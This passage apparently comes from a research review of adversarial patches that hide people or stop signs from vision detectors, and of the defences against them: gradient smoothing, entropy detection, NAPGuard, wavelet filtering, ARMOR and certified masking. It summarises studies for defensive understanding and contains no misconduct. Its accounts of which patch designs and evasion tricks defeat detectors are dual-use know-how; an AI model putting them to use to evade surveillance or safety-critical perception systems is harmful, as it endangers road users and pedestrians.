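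Patch size also complicates the comparison between DAP and NAP. Guesmi and colleagues say that NAP's usual size corresponds to 0.5 on their scale, but they obtained DAP's main result at 0.6. At 0.5, they report that DAP lowers YOLOv3-tiny's mAP to 15.4%, making it a weaker attack than NAP, which lowers it to 10.0%.

Scores depend on what is used as ground truth. The NAP, DAP and DM-NAP papers use the detector's own boxes on unpatched photographs. If a detector finds 70 of 100 people normally and 7 when they carry a patch, it scores 10% against its own boxes but 7% against all the people in the pictures. This also gives each detector a different ground truth.

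Most direct comparisons use detectors from 2016 to 2020 and the same 288 test photographs. The DiffPatch tests include YOLOv12s and two transformer-based detectors, but no unconstrained patch made specifically for any of them. It is therefore unknown how much naturalness reduces attack success against a current detector that the attacker can inspect.

### Photographed comparisons

Few researchers have photographed natural-looking and unconstrained patches under the same conditions. Hu and colleagues compared their NAP shirt only with an ordinary one. Guesmi and colleagues compared DAP with NAP, and Lin and colleagues compared DM-NAP with NAP. Yan and colleagues showed photographs of Diff-NAT beside other natural patches. Wang and colleagues collected 1,131 images of 20 volunteers in nine DiffPatch shirt designs, but did not include a shirt with an unconstrained patch.

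Zhou and colleagues had volunteers hold patches to their chests one to four metres from a phone camera and at angles of up to 90 degrees. The table gives success rates against YOLOv2 over 9,681 photographs.

| Patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| MVPatch, two designs | 22.6%, 26.3% |
| NAP, two designs | 8.3%, 19.4% |
| AdvPatch | 13.6% |
| AdvTexture, an unconstrained cloth pattern | 12.7% |
| Unaltered picture | 5.0% |

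This reverses the digital ranking. On the INRIA photographs, AdvPatch had lowered YOLOv2's mAP to 4.7% and MVPatch only to 30.3%, but in front of the camera MVPatch hid people nearly twice as often as AdvPatch. AdvPatch could rely more on detail or exact placement. However, Zhou and colleagues did not photograph the version of MVPatch without the similarity term, so its advantage may come entirely from attacking five detectors at once. The two NAP designs also differ from each other by 11 points, more than either differs from AdvPatch.

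Attack success depended heavily on distance. At one metre, MVPatch succeeded in 72% of photographs and AdvPatch in 63%, and both did worse further away. NAP and AdvTexture did best at two metres.

Two tests described earlier suggest the opposite. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, NAP averaged 19% over distances up to 41 metres, compared with 42% for T-SEA. In the *AdvReal* clothing tests, NAP did worse than AdvPatch and T-SEA at every distance in good light. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of naturalness either, because the methods differ in other ways too.

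In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested whether a natural patch does more than cover part of the object. They used the NAP method to make peacock, dog and bear patches against YOLOv5m and stuck prints on a stop sign. They then pointed the camera of a small test vehicle running YOLOv5n, a smaller version of the detector, at the sign. For comparison, they also tested plain white and black squares.

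The experiment covered three patch sizes, three positions on the sign and five distances from 30 to 90 centimetres. For each combination, the detector's confidence was averaged over 15 seconds. Without a patch, its confidence in the stop sign was between 0.71 and 0.90. The table gives the average change in confidence for the largest patches.

| Distance | Plain squares | Natural patches |
|---|---|---|
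| 30 cm | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 38 cm | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 45 cm | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 60 cm | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 90 cm | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The natural patches worked better than plain squares only at the two shortest distances. From 45 centimetres on, any effect could have come from covering the sign. The clearest evidence that the optimized pattern itself had an effect comes from the smallest patches at 30 centimetres, where the natural ones lowered confidence by 0.18 on average and the squares did not lower it at all. That advantage nearly disappeared at 38 centimetres.

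D'Urso and colleagues conclude that physical tests need such squares as controls. They did not test an unconstrained patch, so their results cannot show whether a garish pattern would have worked from further away. They report the detector's confidence but not how often it missed the sign, and the vehicle stood still throughout.

A less visible change can be a stronger attack than a patch. In 2025, Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, altered whole photographs by blending in features of another kind of object, then removed any changes that the attack did not need. They printed 100 pictures 10 centimetres wide and photographed them from the same distance. Classifiers used in the optimization gave the intended wrong label 83% of the time, compared with 41% and 45% for two patch attacks. On other classifiers, the rate was 44%, compared with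 14% and 10% for the patches. The altered pictures also stayed closer to the originals by two automatic measures. But the method could change any part of the picture, whereas the patches were limited to one region, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of naturalness on attack success.

### The separate cost of smoothness

The unconstrained patches in these comparisons were already somewhat smooth, because AdvPatch has a total variation (TV) penalty, and so do DAP and MVPatch when the similarity term is off. The differences of roughly 4 to 12 points are therefore the attack success lost to naturalness, beyond any lost to smoothness.

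Smoothness may not reduce attack success, and may even increase it. A moderate total variation (TV) penalty helped in Woo and Lee's aerial tests, although ordinary TV lowered digital success in Singh and colleagues' tests on faces. By the subset argument, adding the penalty cannot help a perfect search reach a lower attack loss, so any gain must come from an imperfect search or from a difference between the loss and what the test measures.

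*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared the frequencies in several patches and found that natural designs had about as much fine detail as others. Removing fine detail doesn't make a patch natural. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes a penalty that suppresses high-frequency noise and blends the patch with clothing, but still lists naturalness as something to improve.

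Measuring how much smoothness and naturalness each reduce attack success would require four patches from the same method: one with neither constraint, one that is only smooth, one that is only natural, and one that is both. DAP comes closest, reporting results for a smooth patch and a patch that is both smooth and natural. Guesmi and colleagues also made a natural patch without the TV penalty but did not report its mAP.

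## Defences that use smoothness and frequency, 2018 to 2026

A patch that fools a detector may still be easy for other software to find. Unconstrained patches are usually a jumble of strong colours, so early defences searched the image for busy regions.

Filtering the whole image was simpler, but the results depended heavily on the filter. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) added a patch covering about 2% of the image to ImageNet photographs, lowering the Inception v3 classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. Total variation (TV) denoising raised it to only 14.5% at best, because TV denoising removes small differences between pixels, and those in a patch are large and concentrated in one place. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, raised accuracy to 63.9% but lowered it on photographs without a patch from 75.6% to 70.6%.

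### Steep changes in brightness

Local gradient smoothing (LGS), the defence that Naseer and colleagues proposed, suppresses only the busy parts of an image. It measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$g=\frac{\|\nabla x\|-\min\|\nabla x\|}{\max\|\nabla x\|-\min\|\nabla x\|}$$

The program divides this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to zero in any block where its average is 0.1 or less. It then darkens what remains:

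$$x'=x\odot(1-\lambda g)$$

The product λg cannot exceed 1. At λ = 2.3, any remaining pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black.

With this setting, accuracy was 70.9% against the 2% patch and 69.4% against a patch covering 4% of the image. The defence lowered accuracy on photographs without a patch from 75.6% to 71.1%. With a weaker setting of λ = 1.5, accuracy was 72.7% on clean photographs but only 55.7% against the larger patch.

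Apart from the rescaling, the average of g in a block is the block's square-root TV divided by its number of pixels. A TV penalty therefore reduces the quantity that LGS compares with its threshold. If g comes from differences between neighbouring pixels, a full-contrast checkerboard averages 1, while a block crossed by one vertical edge averages at most 15/225, or about 0.07, which is below the threshold. Large flat regions can therefore go undetected, however strong their colours are.

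Naseer and colleagues tested an attacker who knew of the defence but ignored it when computing gradients. The attack succeeded 18% of the time against LGS, 73% against JPEG compression and 88% with no defence. They did not test smooth patches.

### Entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, searched for regions with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. For a greyscale window it is usually

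$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. With 256 brightness levels, the maximum is 8 bits. In a comparison of windows of 50 by 50 pixels, patches averaged at least about 30% more entropy than natural images. When Tarchoun and colleagues optimized a patch from a plain square, its entropy rose almost to that of random noise.

Jedi maps the entropy around each pixel and keeps the areas where it exceeds a threshold that adapts to the image. It discards scattered areas, which are often the edges of objects. A small neural network then completes the shape of the suspected patch, and Jedi paints over it with colours from its surroundings.

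On ImageNet, a patch lowered a classifier's accuracy from 74.1% to 39.3%, and Jedi raised it to 64.3%. For person detection, Jedi worked better indoors than outdoors. It raised average precision (AP) from 39.6% to 88.2% on indoor pictures (clean AP 91.5%), but only from 12.2% to 28.0% on the outdoor INRIA photographs (clean AP 53.2%). Outdoor scenes contain more regions that look like patches. *APRICOT* (2019), which tested a different way of finding unusual regions, reports that foliage caused false alarms. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) also relied on patches having high entropy and many edges.

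Jedi was worse at locating natural-looking patches. It located between 87% and 93% of unconstrained patches in three tests, but only 39% of the GAN-generated NAP patches on INRIA, where LGS located 73%. Painting over part of a patch may still be enough to disable it, since Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi restored up to 76% of the detections that NAP had suppressed, while LGS did considerably worse.

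Tarchoun and colleagues also tried to evade Jedi by repeatedly merging similar colours in a patch until its entropy fell below a limit. The resulting patches partly escaped the defence, but their attack success rate (ASR) fell from 64% to 8%. They suggest that adversarial patches may inherently need high entropy.

Camouflage is a counterexample, because a four-colour design has at most 2 bits of entropy, yet the printed AdvCaT clothes usually hid their wearers from detectors. The clothes cover far more of a person than a patch does, which may make up for having few colours. Low entropy also doesn't imply smoothness, because entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. A black-and-white checkerboard has 1 bit of entropy, while a smooth ramp through all 256 greys has 8.

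### NAPGuard

Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on examples instead of fixing a rule for what a patch looks like. They presented it as *NAPGuard* at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. Their dataset contains 9,266 images with 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking. The detector is a version of YOLOv5 that draws boxes around patches instead of ordinary objects.

Wu and colleagues assume that a patch's adversarial features are mostly high-frequency and its natural features mostly low-frequency. During training, they sharpen each image x by subtracting its Laplacian, which measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours:

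$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2x$$

Sharpening makes the surroundings rougher, so that the patch stands out less. The detector must find the patch in both versions, and a further loss term penalizes differences between its internal features for the two:

$$L=0.6\,L_d(x)+0.4\,L_d(G(x))+10\,\|F(x)-F(G(x))\|^2$$

L_d is the usual detection loss, and F gives the internal features. When the trained detector examines a new image, the program first applies a low-pass filter to select regions that should be rich in natural features, then blurs those regions slightly.

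The table gives the AP for locating patches, so here a higher value means a better defence. Each value is an average over three methods for making natural-looking patches.

| Patch detector | AP on natural-looking patches |
|---|---|
| LGS | 5.0% |
| Ad-YOLO | 30.8% |
| YOLOv5 trained on the same dataset | 52.9% |
| NAPGuard | 91.0% |

Wu and colleagues report a 60-point gain over Ad-YOLO, an earlier method that they retrained to find patches and ordinary objects together. The gain over their own plain YOLOv5 is 38 points, and nearly all of it comes from the training step, which raised AP to 90.9% without the blurring. Blurring everything except regions selected for their high frequencies worked about as well as the original blurring step, so the original step adds little evidence for the assumed split between natural and adversarial features.

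LGS also scored at most 13% on every unconstrained patch, so its low score is not specific to natural-looking patches. AP penalizes false alarms, and LGS marked many regions that contained no patch. This may be why it did much better in the Jedi tests, which counted only the patches it located.

Wu and colleagues measured how well NAPGuard finds patches, but not whether removing the patches lets a person detector find the people again. They also did not test patches optimized to evade NAPGuard.

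### Spectral decomposition

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, filled both gaps while testing a defence of their own, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). It uses the Haar wavelet transform, which separates detail by size but also records where in the image it occurs. For a two-by-two block with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the transform computes three differences:

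$$D_h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D_v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D_d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

ASD calculates three differences between the pixels in each two-by-two block, which respond to changes across the block, down it and along its diagonals. It also passes half the sum of the four pixels to the next level, where it repeats the calculation. The three levels cover blocks 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. ASD combines the three differences into one strength, averages that strength over neighbouring blocks, and blurs the image wherever the average exceeds a threshold.

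Adding coarser levels can make detection worse, because a small person may be no larger than the shapes the program is designed to detect. With a single blurred image per test, AP against AdvPatch fell from 79% with three levels to 59% with five. ASD therefore runs the person detector on four versions of the image, one unblurred and the others using one, two or three levels, and merges the boxes. This raised AP to 88% but increased the time per image from 23.3 to 56.8 milliseconds.

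The 88% also depends on adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks designed against ASD. One followed the gradient through the whole defence, another penalized strong wavelet values, and the third kept every pixel within a narrow range of greys so that the program would not flag the patch. On an ordinary Faster R-CNN, the narrow-range attack was the strongest and lowered AP to 59%. On an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, the strongest was the wavelet penalty, which lowered AP only to 88%.

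Zhang and colleagues argue that a patch must be faint to escape the wavelet step, and that adversarial training protects against faint changes. However, they prove only the converse of the first claim, that a faint change produces weak wavelet values. A strong change can also produce weak values if it is smooth. In a ramp from black to white over 100 pixels, the differences at the three levels are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, well below the thresholds of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. The attack with the wavelet penalty could have found such patterns, so its limited success is better evidence for the defence than the proof is.

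The next table compares how well defences work against attackers who knew about them. It gives the average precision (AP) for detecting people, first with an ordinary Faster R-CNN and then with an adversarially trained one.

| Defence | AdvPatch | Adversarial T-shirt | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37%, 55% | 9%, 10% | 0%, 29% | 0%, 40% |
| LGS | 25%, 63% | 4%, 35% | 4%, 45% | 4%, 44% |
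| Jedi | 64%, 72% | 27%, 30% | 2%, 29% | 1%, 41% |
| NAPGuard | 47%, 82% | 11%, 37% | 2%, 28% | 0%, 41% |
| ASD | 59%, 88% | 60%, 62% | 16%, 70% | 5%, 55% |

Against AdvPatch, the ordinary detector had a lower AP with LGS than with no defence. The attacker used gradients computed through LGS, which made this test harder than the one in 2018. ASD combined with adversarial training averaged 69% AP across the four attacks, 22 points more than the next best defence.

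Camouflage was the hardest attack for ASD on both versions of Faster R-CNN. Its fixed palette limits the contrast between neighbouring shapes, and Zhang and colleagues say this weakens its wavelet values. The effects of the palette and the shapes cannot be separated from this result.

They also tested ASD against five existing NAP patches, none of which had been optimized against it, and AP stayed at 90% or above. The result doesn't show how well ASD works against natural-looking patches that are optimized to defeat it.

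In videos of printed AdvCaT clothes, which were also made without ASD in mind, AP was 6% with no defence and 19% with ASD alone. LGS raised it to 99% and Jedi to 93%, far more than they did in the tests with informed attackers. Adversarial training alone gave 100%, so the wavelet step was unnecessary for these clothes.

### Motion blur

A moving target blurs its own patch, which might make a separate defence unnecessary. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested this with overhead pictures of three palm-sized toy cars driven by pull-back motors. They optimized the patch design with a TV penalty and expectation over transformation (EOT), then put printed patches on the cars' roofs. The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present; the usual threshold for reporting one is 0.5.

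| Detector | Moving car, no patch | Moving car, printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned on the original street | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| ARMOR | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Motion blur alone did not stop the patch. The test did not include a patch optimized without the TV penalty, so it does not show whether the pattern survived because it was smooth. Wang and colleagues also do not report how many pixels the blur covered, which makes the result hard to apply to full-sized traffic. Huang and colleagues had found that motion blur weakened their printed clothing patterns.

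ARMOR trains the detector to withstand patches instead of searching for them. It blacks out the background in training pictures and puts patches of random noise on the cars, so that the detector learns to recognize a car even when part of the roof looks strange. In digital tests on real cars, average confidence was 0.62 against a patch optimized with knowledge of the defence, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the other methods. A different starting pattern lowered this to 0.48. One drawback is ARMOR's low confidence on moving cars without patches, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training on pictures without motion blur.

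The digital tests also included a defence based on JPEG compression. It worked well against random noise patches but did little against the optimized patches, which were smoother.

### Guarantees that ignore appearance

Certified defences make no assumption about what a patch looks like. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes only that the patch fits inside a square of known size, anywhere in the image. It covers part of the image with a square mask, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The masks overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch.

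If every masked copy gets the same label, the program outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and tries every possible second mask on it. If a copy keeps its label under every second mask, the program outputs that label. If no copy does, the program outputs the majority label.

The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image:

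- The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch and that copy gets the right label.
- A copy with a wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label.
- If the majority is wrong, the copy whose mask covers the patch disagrees with it and passes the second round, so the program outputs the right label.

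This argument does not depend on the patch's colours, because a mask that covers the patch hides noise, a smooth blob or a realistic image of a dog equally well.

The cost comes from the masks. If there are k positions along an image side of n pixels and the patch is p pixels wide, the step s between positions and the mask width m are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

A patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions along each side, the mask moves 33 pixels at a time and is 64 pixels wide, which gives it four times the area of the patch. Classifying a clean image usually takes 36 runs of the classifier, and checking the guarantee takes 666, one for each distinct pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself.

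On ImageNet, PatchCleanser, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and could guarantee the right label for 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on clean images, while undefended classifiers reached 80% to 90%. When Tarchoun and colleagues compared defences on another classifier, PatchCleanser with 36 masks was about as accurate under attack as Jedi but took roughly ten times as long.

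Masks do more harm when the classifier was not trained on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two ordinary classifiers. Training the classifiers on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

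Defences that offer a weaker guarantee lose less accuracy. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a method that certifies detection of an attack rather than recovery of the correct label. At one setting, its certified accuracy was only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below its clean accuracy on three datasets. But Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit such a system by triggering constant alarms, which is a problem if no person is available to take over.

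Patch size is the main limit on these guarantees. *CertMask* (2025), a later masking defence, gives guarantees for patches that occupy 1% to 3% of an ImageNet picture. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the right label stays among a classifier's top few answers, and reports that certified accuracy falls almost linearly as the patch grows. Adversarial clothes are far larger than the patches *CertMask* handles. Wang and colleagues also describe certified defences for object detectors as rare.

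Appearance can still matter indirectly if a natural-looking patch has to be larger to work. The flower patches by Doan and colleagues had to cover at least about twice as much of the image as the noisy versions to be highly effective against one classifier. Both kinds of patch are larger than those in the ImageNet tests of PatchCleanser and CertMask, but a defender would need larger masks to cover the flowers and would have to accept lower accuracy.
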